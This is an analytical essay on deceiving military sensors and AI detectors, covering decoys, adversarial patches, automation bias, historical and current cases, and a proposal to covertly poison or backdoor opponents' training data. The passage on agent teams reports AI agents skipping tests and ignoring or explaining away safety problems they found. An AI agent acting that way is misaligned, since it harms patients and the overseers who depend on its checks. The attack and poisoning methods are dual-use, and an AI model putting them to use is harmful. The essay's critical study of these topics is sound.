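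Software can also make one sensor depend on another in this way. Zhou and colleagues describe a model for cars that first finds the centres of objects in the camera's picture and then looks for radar points that belong to them. If the camera misses a vehicle, the software has no centre to match with that vehicle's radar points. One can therefore tell little about a system's protection from a list of its sensors unless the list also shows which ones work without prompting from another.

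### When sources share an origin

In the example with independent sensors, three alarms gave a probability of about 99 percent. If two of those alarms come from programs that analyse the same photograph and always agree, the second adds no information, and the correct probability is 45 percent. Software that assumes independence still gives 99 percent. Using different photographs doesn't fully solve the problem if both detectors started from the same public model and inherited its errors.

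Different sensors can also depend on the same service. Ships usually get their AIS position from satellite navigation, such as GPS, and drones use it to locate their pictures. Interference with GPS could shift the positions given by a ship's honest broadcast and a drone's photograph of it in the same direction, so that the two agree on the wrong place. The day before the Skipper's false broadcast, interference made its reported position jump into a circling pattern at an Iranian oil terminal for about half an hour. SkyTruth notes that such interference now affects many GPS users. Sentinel-1 was a better check because the ship had no influence on what the satellite recorded.

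### Objects that fool several sensors at once

RAND's 2022 statement that attacks work on only one type of sensor was already too broad at the time. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects from 2021 that fooled both cameras and lidar, and a 2024 study that used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar.

Visible and infrared cameras are easier to fool together, because paint affects both. A dark surface absorbs more sunlight than a light one and gets warmer. Long, Jiang and colleagues, some of them from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, used this effect in *CDUPatch* (2025) to design a single printed board for vehicle roofs. They photographed boards of many colours with both kinds of camera and trained a small network to predict how bright each colour looks in infrared. They could then adjust one pattern to lower the detector's confidence in both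 images. They tested the finished boards, which measured 1.2 by 1.2 metres, with drones that carried both cameras.

They give this formula for the temperature of a surface in the sun:

T = (αG / (εσ) + T_air⁴)^(1/4)

α is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. G is the strength of the sunlight, ε measures how well the surface radiates heat, σ is a physical constant, and temperatures are in kelvins. With G at 500 watts per square metre, ε at 0.9 and air at 20 °C, black reaches 84 °C and white 38 °C. The real gap is smaller because the formula ignores cooling by the wind. At night G is zero and every colour has the temperature of the air, so the infrared pattern should fade after sunset, when the defender needs the infrared camera most.

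Clothing with metal film avoids that problem by using the wearer's body heat. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) divided a shirt and trousers into 25-millimetre squares. Each square was either printed fabric, which shows a colour and lets body heat through, or thin aluminium film, which looks cooler to a thermal camera. The team chose the material and colours together, with full knowledge of the detectors. Wearers escaped detection an average of 99.6 percent of the time in simulation and 71.0 percent in physical tests. The detectors used early, mid-level and late fusion, so changing the stage of fusion doesn't prevent the deception. The team also fooled separate visible and thermal detectors. But these were people seen from the ground, and squares of that size would be too small to see in a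 satellite image.

A dummy launcher with a metal frame, a heater and a radio transmitter can produce the same readings as a real one on a camera, a radar, a thermal camera and a receiver, even though each sensor measures it correctly. Suppose a deceiver places 100 such dummies in the region with 100 real launchers and a million places. The camera, radar and receiver all raise an alarm at about 73 real launchers, all 100 dummies and, by chance, one empty place. The probability that a triple alarm marks a real launcher falls from 99 to 42 percent, because requiring all three sensors to agree rules out none of the dummies. A fourth sensor helps only if it measures something the dummies lack, such as the deep tracks that a heavy launcher leaves in soft ground.

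## What happens after a machine has been deceived

A dummy launcher that sets off alarms from a camera, a radar and a receiver goes onto the defender's map, where analysts and other programs can act on it. The error then spreads, but each person who handles it has a chance to correct it. A real launcher that sets off no alarm leaves only a picture in an archive, and nobody has a particular reason to look for it.

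### Searching the rejected images

Failing to detect a launcher can affect later work. The analyst reports no launchers at the site, collection managers point the camera elsewhere, and the next analyst may cite the first report as evidence that the site is empty.

The defender can have staff check a sample of the chips that the detector rejected. Suppose 20 hidden launchers lie among a million rejected chips, one per chip, and staff review a random 1 percent. Each launcher has a 99 percent chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that staff see at least one is

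1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

Even this requires checking 10,000 chips, about nine times as many as the analysts in the earlier example could review in a day. If they check 1,100, the chance is only 2 percent.

Choosing the chips more carefully helps a great deal. Launchers need firm ground and a road. Suppose 5 percent of the rejected chips show such places, and those chips include 16 of the 20 launchers. If staff draw their whole sample of 10,000 from those chips, they check a fifth of them, and the chance of seeing a launcher rises to 97 percent. A deceiver who learns of this rule can move the launchers elsewhere, although that may be difficult with heavy vehicles.

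| How staff choose 10,000 chips | Chance of seeing a launcher, 16 of 20 in likely places | Chance if the deceiver moves all 20 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 18% | 18% |
| All from likely places | 97% | 0% |
| Half from likely places, half at random | 83% | 10% |

Staff could also check the chips that scored just below the detector's threshold. This would catch many accidental misses, but a strong attack may push a launcher's score far below it. All these figures assume that staff recognise every launcher they look at, which is reasonable when the launcher carries a brightly coloured patch but optimistic when it is under a good camouflage net.

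### How a false target spreads

Some systems pass on a detection before anyone has checked it. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship tracking and social media. Palantir says the product can notify users automatically when the data match a rule the users have set. If the rule is "three launchers within ten kilometres", two real launchers and one dummy are enough to trigger a notification. A collection manager may then spend the next satellite pass on the dummy. If the new picture shows the same object, the database has two dated sightings, which look like confirmation.

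A British police case shows how a machine's false statement can spread, although nobody planted this one. In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave Birmingham's safety advisory group a report about supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, who were due to play Aston Villa. The report mentioned a 2023 match against West Ham United that never took place. Cooke (2026) writes in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that a member of the force attributed the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Some of the report's material had not gone through the force's intelligence staff, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. One officer told the inspectors that the force then based its main media messages on the report.

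The chief constable told a parliamentary committee on 6 January 2026 that the force hadn't used AI to prepare the report. That was more than ten weeks after the false match appeared in the report and six weeks after a newspaper questioned its accuracy. He later admitted in a letter to MPs that Copilot was the source, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. An intelligence agency could have the same difficulty tracing a planted claim if its staff don't record which tools they used.

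The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) attributes the ban on Maccabi fans to the false information. Cooke's chronology doesn't support this, since the group had advised the ban on 16 October, eight days before it received the report. However, the group's chair intended to use the report to reconsider the matter. Cooke also found that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's expectations, had influenced the force's assessment. A deceiver who knows what analysts expect can exploit this bias.

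### Deceived outputs as training data

Decoys that nobody recognises can also spoil the training data. In the earlier example, decoys caused 4,500 alarms a day, real targets caused 90, and empty ground caused 1,000. If the agency retrained its detector on all these alarms without reviewing them, fewer than 2 percent of the pictures labelled "target" would show a real target.

Missed targets enter training data more slowly. Developers also need pictures of empty ground, and they may take them from the chips the detector rejected. If they use a random 1 percent of a day's million rejected chips, the 20 hidden launchers contribute an average of one picture every five days, among 50,000 others. This would probably do little harm if the launchers all looked different. But if they all had the same unusual net, the detector could learn to treat that net as a sign of empty ground, much as it would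 learn a backdoor trigger.

Both calculations are illustrations, and real effects would depend on how the agency selects and labels its examples. The simplest protection is to keep unreviewed outputs out of the training data, but automatic labelling then saves much less labour.

### How people respond to machine advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice when identifying aircraft. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to use features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which could be right or wrong, from what they believed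 was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With other factors held constant, the chance of switching in response to the AI was 20 percent for those who had the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the advice could be right, so switching more often doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement.

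Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9.0 percent. When only trials with wrong advice were analyzed, with adjustments for factors such as accuracy during practice, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

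Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials. This result is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But their totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are very close to the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, about 519 and 1,580 based on the study's other figures. The count therefore probably includes trials in which participants were right at first, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer.

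The cadets' better performance may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment can't establish the cause. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did. More importantly for deception, everyone saw the aircraft and gave an answer before receiving advice. An analyst who works from a detector's alerts never sees a launcher that the detector missed, and the experiment didn't test whether people fail to act when there is no alert.

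A reliable detector can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported more errors from automation bias when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Months of good performance in peacetime could therefore make analysts more likely to accept the output of a deceived detector on the first day of a war.

### What a warning label might change

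None of these experiments tested labels on finished intelligence, such as NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT". The closest evidence comes from the cadets, who switched in 8.5 percent of cases when they read that the source of the advice had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when they read that it was still being tested. The rates were 6.5 percent for AI and 6.1 percent for human analysts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

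This suggests that a statement about testing would affect readers more than the words "machine-generated". It could also mislead them, because a detector may have passed extensive tests on ordinary pictures but none on pictures altered by an opponent. A more useful label would show the type of test and whether anyone had compared the output with the original image.

### Teams of agents that check less

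If an agency gives the checking to AI agents, dividing the task among several of them may make checks less likely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

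With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's behaviour is therefore hard to predict from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's performance on another task.

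Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data and to discover that it would miss patients. When they did discover a problem, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. In the sepsis task, single agents scored on average 24 points higher than teams across the five models. Accounting for how often agents tested the program, discovered problems and fixed them reduced this gap to 4 points. These differences explained less of the gap in the news task, and explained it consistently only for Opus 4.7.

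Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy combined a shared document on safety requirements with one agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any part of it. This brought teams close to the level of single agents in most cases.

Intelligence pipelines have a similar division of labour. One agent might translate a call, another extract the names and a third write the summary, with none of them comparing the summary with the recording. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about such pipelines, since Srinivasan and colleagues used one company's models, deliberately set conflicting goals, and had no one trying to deceive the agents. Their agents also built software, whereas agents in an intelligence pipeline would mostly process a stream of documents. The result does support having one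 agent run recordings with known contents through the whole chain. That agent should preferably use a different model from the others, so that one deception is less likely to fool them all.

### Noticing, repairing and redeploying

At RAND, Zhang and colleagues base their advice on the contest between radar and countermeasures in the Second World War. Both sides repeatedly defeated each other's devices, and the faster side to recognise a defeat and field a replacement gained an advantage. They apply the same cycle to AI, with these estimates:

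| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Highly variable |
| Develop a software fix, countermeasures or new procedures | Days to weeks |
| Distribute new software | Hours |
| Train staff | Weeks |

The spot-check example shows why the first step varies so much. If the 20 launchers stay hidden and staff review a new random 1 percent of rejected chips every day, they need 15 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one launcher. With only two hidden launchers, they need 149 days. If a software fix takes two weeks, doing it twice as fast saves one week, whereas better sampling could save months.

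Statistical alerts may be quicker. In the earlier example, hiding lowered the daily number of alarms by 45, not much more than the chance variation of about 30. Averaging over five days reduces that variation to about 14, which makes the drop easier to detect. Real alarm counts also change with clouds, seasons and troop movements, so an analyst would still have to find out whether the drop had an innocent cause.

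New software doesn't correct old reports or remove false entries from databases and training sets. Errors persist easily, as in the police case, where the October report repeated inaccurate statements from a letter sent two weeks earlier. An agency can find the affected reports more quickly if it records which detections and model version each report relied on.

### Rejecting correct outputs

Once users know that an opponent has deceived their software, they may also reject its correct outputs. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust AI more after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. Suppose analysts who have wasted days on decoys start dismissing half of all alarms without looking. They then review 45 of the 90 real targets that the detector flagged, as many as if the deceiver had halved the detector's recall. A deceiver can therefore benefit from letting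 the defender discover a deception. Zhang and colleagues also recognise that large numbers of decoys could eventually force a defender to ignore its AI.

People can die when a crew rejects a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. In 2003, by contrast, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Neither case involved deception, but together they show that it is poor advice to tell crews simply to trust the machine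 more or to trust it less.

Suspending a deceived system is reasonable if people can do the work without it. West Midlands Police suspended Copilot, according to the OECD, and its officers could still look up football matches in other ways. An agency that rejects a million image chips a day has no such alternative. It could instead distrust only the outputs that the deception could have affected, for example by sending all detections of one type of aircraft to analysts until developers have repaired the model. Staff also need practice in recognising errors. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the Chinese army already gives its teams this practice.

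### Deception and escalation

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) warn in *China's AI Arsenal* that deceiving military software could escalate a crisis without either side intending it. They base their argument on thousands of the Chinese army's procurement requests, some of which ask for decision aids that rely on open sources. An opponent might try to confuse such tools by flooding social media with false signals or disrupting commercial satellite imagery. Bresnick and colleagues also think that China may be tempted to use AI to make up for inexperienced officers, who would presumably be less able to spot a false output.

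Suppose an army fills an empty border base with dummy launchers to draw the defender's aircraft away from another front. The defender's software reports a build-up, a language model estimates that an attack is likely, and a commander puts missile units on alert. The deceiver's satellites then record a real alert. If the deceiver's staff don't realise their dummies caused it, they may treat it as preparation for an attack and put their own forces on alert.

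People could stop this sequence at several points, but some outputs are harder to check than others. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, points out that an operator can compare a reported tank with the sensor data, but often has nothing to compare with a generated assessment of what the enemy will do. In the invented crisis, a closer look at the base might reveal the dummies, but no picture could directly confirm or refute the estimate that an attack is likely.

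Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, likewise warn that misleading inputs could cause a decision aid to misidentify targets, and that such errors could lead to unintended escalation even with a human formally in control. They cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which leading language models showed a strong bias towards escalation under time pressure. A false report of an attack might trigger that bias, although the cited research doesn't show what happens when someone deceives the model.

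The procurement requests also show only that China wants decision aids, not that its commanders would act on a false warning without checking it. Deception can delay escalation, because a defender who hasn't noticed an opponent's hidden launchers has no reason to respond to them. Leaders who know that their software can be deceived may wait for confirmation from another source. They are least able to wait when they believe missiles will arrive within minutes, since the next satellite pass may be hours away.

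## What armed forces have planned, practised and done

Armed forces acted on warnings sorted by computer long before they had neural networks. In late 1967 the US Air Force began using a system called Igloo White to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the Americans planted some 20,000 sensors along the trail, most of which detected sound or ground vibrations. Aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two IBM computers processed them for analysts. Bombers could sometimes reach a convoy within five minutes.

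### Igloo White and the stories of fooled sensors

A convoy passing a string of four to six ground sensors set them off one after another. The computer printed how active each sensor was each minute, on a scale from 0 to 9. If trucks set off one sensor at 22:00 and another 850 metres farther at 22:03, they were moving at 17 kilometres an hour. The longer each sensor stayed active, the more trucks there probably were. Analysts needed the whole sequence because wind, thunder and frogs could also set off a sensor.

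The magazine reports, without giving a source, that the North Vietnamese drove animals up the trail and hung buckets of urine in trees to fool the sensors, some of which detected sweat and urine chemically. In other stories, they moved the sensors or drove trucks in circles around them to imitate a large convoy. A former target analyst at the centre disputes these stories on a tour company's website, The Ho Chi Minh Trail. He argues that a missing sensor would have been obvious in the printouts, and that driving in circles on narrow, cratered roads would have been extremely difficult at night and easy to see by day. He adds that the Air Force's official history, *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), doesn't mention such tactics.

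His reasoning is convincing for a whole string, since a truck circling one sensor wouldn't set off the others in order. It is weaker for single sensors. When one became very active by itself, the analysts assumed it was faulty, so they would have dismissed a clumsy spoofing attempt too.

The evidence for cruder methods is better. Captured North Vietnamese soldiers told American interrogators that they burned sensors, stabbed them with bayonets, or turned them upside down and pushed the antennas into the ground. These men had all travelled on foot, so their statements aren't evidence of what truck crews did. In September 1971, the centre reported that the enemy had never tried to jam the system. The interference it had recorded seems to have come from American bombers jamming North Vietnamese radars.

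The most effective countermeasure was probably to use roads without sensors. In 1971 the sensors covered only 3.5 percent of the roads in Laos that trucks could use, and the North Vietnamese were building a mile or two of new road a day even at the peak of the bombing. In 1972 their tanks came all the way down the Ho Chi Minh Trail undetected and appeared in South Vietnam.

The Air Force could not reliably tell how often false alarms had misled it, because nobody could count the wrecks. In April 1971, US Senate staff pointed out that the Air Force claimed to have hit more trucks in the past year than the American embassy believed existed in North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 percent. The historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported, which makes them plausible but doesn't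 prove them.

### China's "counter-AI warfare"

Singer and Graham report that the Chinese army treats an opponent's AI as a set of targets and calls its plans for attacking them "counter-AI warfare". In May 2025 the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, argued for attacking data, algorithms and computing power at the same time.

Attacks on data include inserting corrupted examples into an opponent's data and using coatings and transmitters to give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another. The newspaper also suggests imitating a different engine's vibrations. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to cause errors or fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power range from bombing data centres to filling the battlefield with electromagnetic noise that the opponent's computers waste capacity processing.

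Much of the first group is traditional camouflage, which would also mislead a human analyst. The second group is the vaguest. It includes disrupting an AI's "reward" signals. Developers use these to train certain kinds of model, but a finished image detector doesn't have any. Bombing a data centre isn't deception, and it immediately alerts the defender.

Chinese companies sell equipment that would suit these plans. JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and Huaqin Technology sells camouflage against radar, infrared and ordinary cameras. Chengdu M&S Electronics lists devices that create false radar targets. The advertisements don't show what the army has bought or how well the equipment works against software.

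There is some evidence of training. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its exercises, so pilots had to tell them apart. Chinese military writers also want war games in which instructors can see when an officer overrides a wrong algorithm and have the officer explain why.

### The exercise at Zhurihe

Singer and Graham's main example is a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue side fired on the Red side's artillery and seemed to destroy it. When Blue began to move to avoid return fire, the controllers called a halt and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. Red's commander said afterwards that he had set out dummy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. He said that these fooled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and that Blue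 then revealed the position of its guns by firing.

This is the winning commander's version of an exercise in which umpires decided the losses. It doesn't establish whether the software mislabelled the dummies or whether Blue's officers would have fired at them anyway. To find out, the army would have to repeat the exercise with people sorting the same sensor data without the software. The account does show how a decoy can lead the enemy to expose its guns as well as waste ammunition. Software that shortens the time between detection and firing may make a deceived side expose them sooner.

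### Decoys, painted aircraft and tyres in the war in Ukraine

*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes several deceptions from the war in Ukraine. The table also includes two measures on Russian airfields that are easy to see from above.

| Case | Seen | Intended | Effect shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian decoy drones | Dozens launched almost every night | To overload Ukraine's air defences and confuse commanders about the real targets | More objects for the defenders to track, but no measured effect on software |
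| Voices near Lyptsi, December 2024 | Speakers behind Russian lines playing recordings of Ukrainians | To suggest soldiers where there were none | Ukraine took the trench, but other surprises may explain its success |
| Ukrainian troops near Sumy, 2024 | A large, real force near the border | To look like protection against a Russian attack | The force attacked Russia's Kursk region by surprise |
| Painted shapes | Outlines of aircraft on the ground | Probably to draw attacks away from real aircraft | None |
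| Tyres | Car tyres laid on parked Russian aircraft | Possibly to confuse image recognition | No published measurement |

The tyres placed on aircraft are the most relevant case because an official of US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, linked them to confused image recognition. The explanation is plausible, since a detector trained on bare wings may rely on their outline, which tyres would interrupt. In the tests with car roofs, random patterns caused much of the loss in accuracy, so a cover may work without a specially computed pattern. But the tyres might also be meant to protect the aircraft from small explosive drones, and the official's remark doesn't establish how often software missed an aircraft with tyres on it. A person would recognise such an aircraft immediately. The detector's operators could also retrain it easily, because the aircraft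 stand in the open and satellites can photograph them at every pass.

Aircraft painted on the ground are easier to expose because they cast no shadow, return no aircraft-shaped radar echo and never move. They could still fool software that examines a single photograph, or the camera of a cheap drone on its final approach.

Even software that counted every vehicle near Sumy correctly would not have exposed the deception, because the build-up was real and the mistake lay in explaining it. Ryan and Singer compare the case with 1973, when Egypt passed off its preparations for attacking Israel as routine exercises. At Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked where the Russians weren't expecting it and used dozens of armed ground robots, so nobody can tell how much the recorded voices contributed. The recordings were meant for soldiers to hear, although they would probably also have set off a microphone like those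 used on the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

American doctrine, as Ryan and Singer quote it, counts a deception as successful only if it causes a commander to make a particular decision, so making a machine mislabel an object is not enough. The enemy's reconnaissance system is normally just the channel that carries the false information. By that standard, the tyres work only if they lead someone not to attack an aircraft. A Marine Corps publication from 2022 also treats "the machine the human relies on" as a target of deception in its own right.

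### Chinese systems that would read open sources

China also plans software that others could try to deceive. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the Chinese army published in 2023 and 2024. Several describe systems that would gather public material automatically, using methods such as "deep web crawling and big data mining".

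| Planned system | Material it would read |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of social unrest, political tension and natural disasters | News, social media and business data |
| A map of major events around the world | Locations from news reports, commercial vendors and governments |
| A group of AI models working together | Video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources |
| Summaries of foreign developments | Text on policy changes, laboratory research, think-tank reports and epidemics |
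| Translation and search of foreign broadcasts | English-language audio and video |
| A record of normal traffic at sea | Ships' AIS broadcasts |

A deceiver wouldn't need to break into any of these systems, because anyone can post on social media or publish a report. The shipping record could be especially vulnerable. If the Chinese software learned from false tracks like those created for almost one hundred warships in 2020 and 2021, it might treat a warship's presence off a certain coast as normal.

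The army seems to expect some forgeries. One request is for software to detect deepfakes (convincing fake pictures and recordings of people), with four detection models and three sets of test data. Another is for a system to produce deepfakes from a library of material in at least ten languages.

The requests show what the army wanted to try. Most have small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues don't know which projects produced working software or whether any unit adopted it. They also warn that the United States may have to change how it signals its intentions if China uses software to interpret world events. Deception could make signalling harder, because many false reports about American movements would give the Chinese army good reason to distrust a true one.

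### The case for secretly poisoning an opponent's data

Several Western writers want their own side to practise this kind of deception. Singer and Graham recommend that units playing the enemy in American exercises get AI-assisted reconnaissance and deception equipment. Ryan and Singer mention an argument that AI favours the side that hides, because that side can use complete data on its own forces to plan how to confuse the searcher, whose data is incomplete and possibly false. But the hiding side still doesn't know how the opponent's detector works.

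The most far-reaching proposal comes from Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Conti argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data on which opponents such as China and Russia train military AI, starting in peacetime. Poisoning data takes fewer resources than finding and removing the poisoned data. It could, for example, make an opponent's drone misidentify undisguised American vehicles.

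Conti thinks recruiting an engineer who works on the opponent's AI is the surest method, but also the hardest and riskiest. Agents could also reach the data through a laboratory, university or military contractor. Either route would be more certain to work than staging scenes for a satellite. If no such engineer can be recruited, Conti prefers small changes that build up over time, or a backdoor.

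Conti's proposal aims to keep the poison hidden, but also to make opponents lose confidence in their AI and go back to slower human decisions. These aims conflict, because opponents would lose confidence only if they noticed errors, and those errors would lead them to look for the poison. An American planner would have to choose between saving a hidden backdoor for one important day and causing visible errors that spread distrust.

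Opponents could also retaliate, and Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military systems use open-source, commercial and foreign data. According to the article, poisoned data makes a particular misidentification more likely but cannot guarantee it.

### What the law would require

American law defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the government's role. The president must approve it in a formal decision called a finding, and Congress must be notified. Conti argues that data poisoning fits this definition, with an intelligence agency in charge and the Pentagon providing technical help.

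The law of armed conflict applies during an armed conflict, but Conti recommends following three of its principles in peacetime too, as a matter of policy. Distinction would mean poisoning only military systems, such as a model that identifies military vehicles. Proportionality would mean limiting the trigger to clearly defined military situations, so that harm to civilians isn't excessive. Necessity would require a concrete military advantage.

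These principles are harder to apply to a model than to a bomb. If poisoning makes a model worse at telling American army trucks from civilian ones, the opponent may spare some army trucks and attack some civilian ones. The opponent would have fired, but the United States would have helped cause the error. Conti recognises that an opponent could blame the United States for civilian deaths, especially if it found evidence of tampering.

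The law permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys but forbids perfidy, which includes killing an enemy by pretending to have a protected status, such as that of medical personnel. A crew might use a computed pattern to make software label its missile launcher "ambulance", although no person would mistake it for one. Lawyers would then have to decide whether deceiving only the software counts as perfidy.

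### The danger to civilian data

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn in *The Data Is the Target* that corrupting data could become a military strategy, with potentially profound consequences for civilians who use the same data. The Chinese requests illustrate this risk, because nearly all the material in the table comes from civilian sources. A false report of an epidemic, written to mislead Chinese forecasting software, would also reach doctors and journalists. False AIS tracks could confuse ships that rely on AIS to avoid collisions.

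Conti's idea of a narrow trigger might limit the harm from a backdoor in a military model, but not from a false news story, which misleads everyone who believes it. Military and civilian users may also share a model. Bresnick and Probasco cite reports that Iran recently used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. If those models came from American companies, poisoning them to mislead Iran would also harm the companies' other customers.

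### Computed patterns and poisoned data in the public record

None of these cases shows an adversarial patch or a poisoned data set deceiving an intelligence service. The dummies at Zhurihe and the tyres on Russian aircraft required no knowledge of a model's weights. Conti proposes poisoning without citing an operation that used it, and Carlini and colleagues found no sign of poisoning through expired web domains.

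This is only weak evidence that no such operation has taken place. A service deceived by one might not know, and would have good reason to keep quiet if it found out. Physical tricks are also more likely to become public, because commercial satellites can photograph tyres on a bomber but not 250 altered documents in a training set.

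## Whether a model is easier to fool than a trained analyst

The exercise at Zhurihe doesn't show whether the dummy guns fooled people or software. Which of the two is easier to fool also depends on what "easier" means. A computed pattern is cheap to print but hard to design, while a dummy launcher may take weeks to build but fool anyone who sees it. The table divides the question into six parts. The entries for models come from the experiments described so far, but those for analysts are mostly reasonable guesses, because few researchers have measured how easily analysts are fooled.

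| Part of "easier" | Against a model | Against a trained analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | A similar model, and the sensor's resolution and angle | What the analyst expects to see |
| Cost | Low for a printed pattern, once someone has computed it | Higher for a dummy or net that survives a close look |
| Chance of success | Nearly 100 percent in some digital tests, often close to zero outdoors | Hardly measured |
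| Repeatability | Every copy of the model tends to make the same error | Analysts differ from one another and from day to day |
| Risk of discovery | High if a person looks, since many patterns are conspicuous | Lower, since the disguise has to look ordinary |
| Time to repair | Days to weeks for a software fix, hours to distribute it | Weeks to train staff |

Repeatability matters most to a deceiver who has to hide many things at once. Suppose 50 launchers carry the same disguise, which has a 20 percent chance of fooling the defender's model and the same chance of fooling any one analyst. If one model judges every site and the disguise works equally well everywhere, there is a 20 percent chance that all 50 launchers stay hidden. If 50 analysts each judge one site independently, ten launchers stay hidden on average, and someone will almost certainly spot one and warn the others. The real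 difference is smaller, because analysts who learn from the same manuals tend to make the same mistakes, and changes in light make the disguise work better at some sites than at others.

### The case that models are easier to fool

Sam Tangredi, a retired US Navy captain, argues that AI is easy to deceive because companies built most commercial systems on the assumption that nobody would try. In his example, a shopper who has never played tennis clicks on tennis rackets, and the retailer's software profiles the shopper as a tennis player. But a shop assistant who saw only those clicks would probably draw the same conclusion, so the example shows the harm false data does to any reader, human or machine. Tangredi's remedy fits this reading, because he wants the Pentagon to invest at least as much in sensors as in AI, and a sensor could show whether the shopper had ever stepped onto a tennis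 court.

Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, come closer to identifying a real difference between people and machines. They write that machine-learning systems can "fail in ways unimaginable for humans", and mention an experiment in which rotating a revolver in a scene made software label it a mousetrap. However, they open with a story in which an automated vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, and American tanks shoot at their own side. The story is based on a real event, but the tanks involved had no automated vision, so people presumably made the error that the story attributes to a machine.

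An article from the U.S. Naval Institute gives examples of small changes that people would ignore. Researchers put a few pieces of black tape on a stop sign, and a Tesla read it as a speed-limit sign. If a ship classifier has learned that destroyers are grey and container ships are black, blue or green, repainting a destroyer could be enough to fool it, though a person would still notice the guns.

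The same article concedes that a navy would have to base its disguises on guesses about the opponent's model. It also predicts that such models will be harder to deceive than a 19th-century captain with a dim telescope. But that captain's main problem was his poor telescope, and a modern analyst has much better pictures.

### The case that ordinary deception works better

Zhang and colleagues at RAND conclude that computed attacks are hard to design and use in the field, and that cheaper, ordinary techniques often work better. In their speech tests, for example, static worked better. They couldn't reproduce some published attacks and suspect that the researchers who published them had picked their best examples.

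This argument is about methods of attack and doesn't settle whether analysts are harder to fool than software. The speech tests may even suggest that software is easier to fool, because it failed on changes that people couldn't hear. But RAND didn't test people on the same task. The software had to pick the right speaker out of 100, and a person who had heard samples of 100 strangers' voices might do no better, even with a clear recording.

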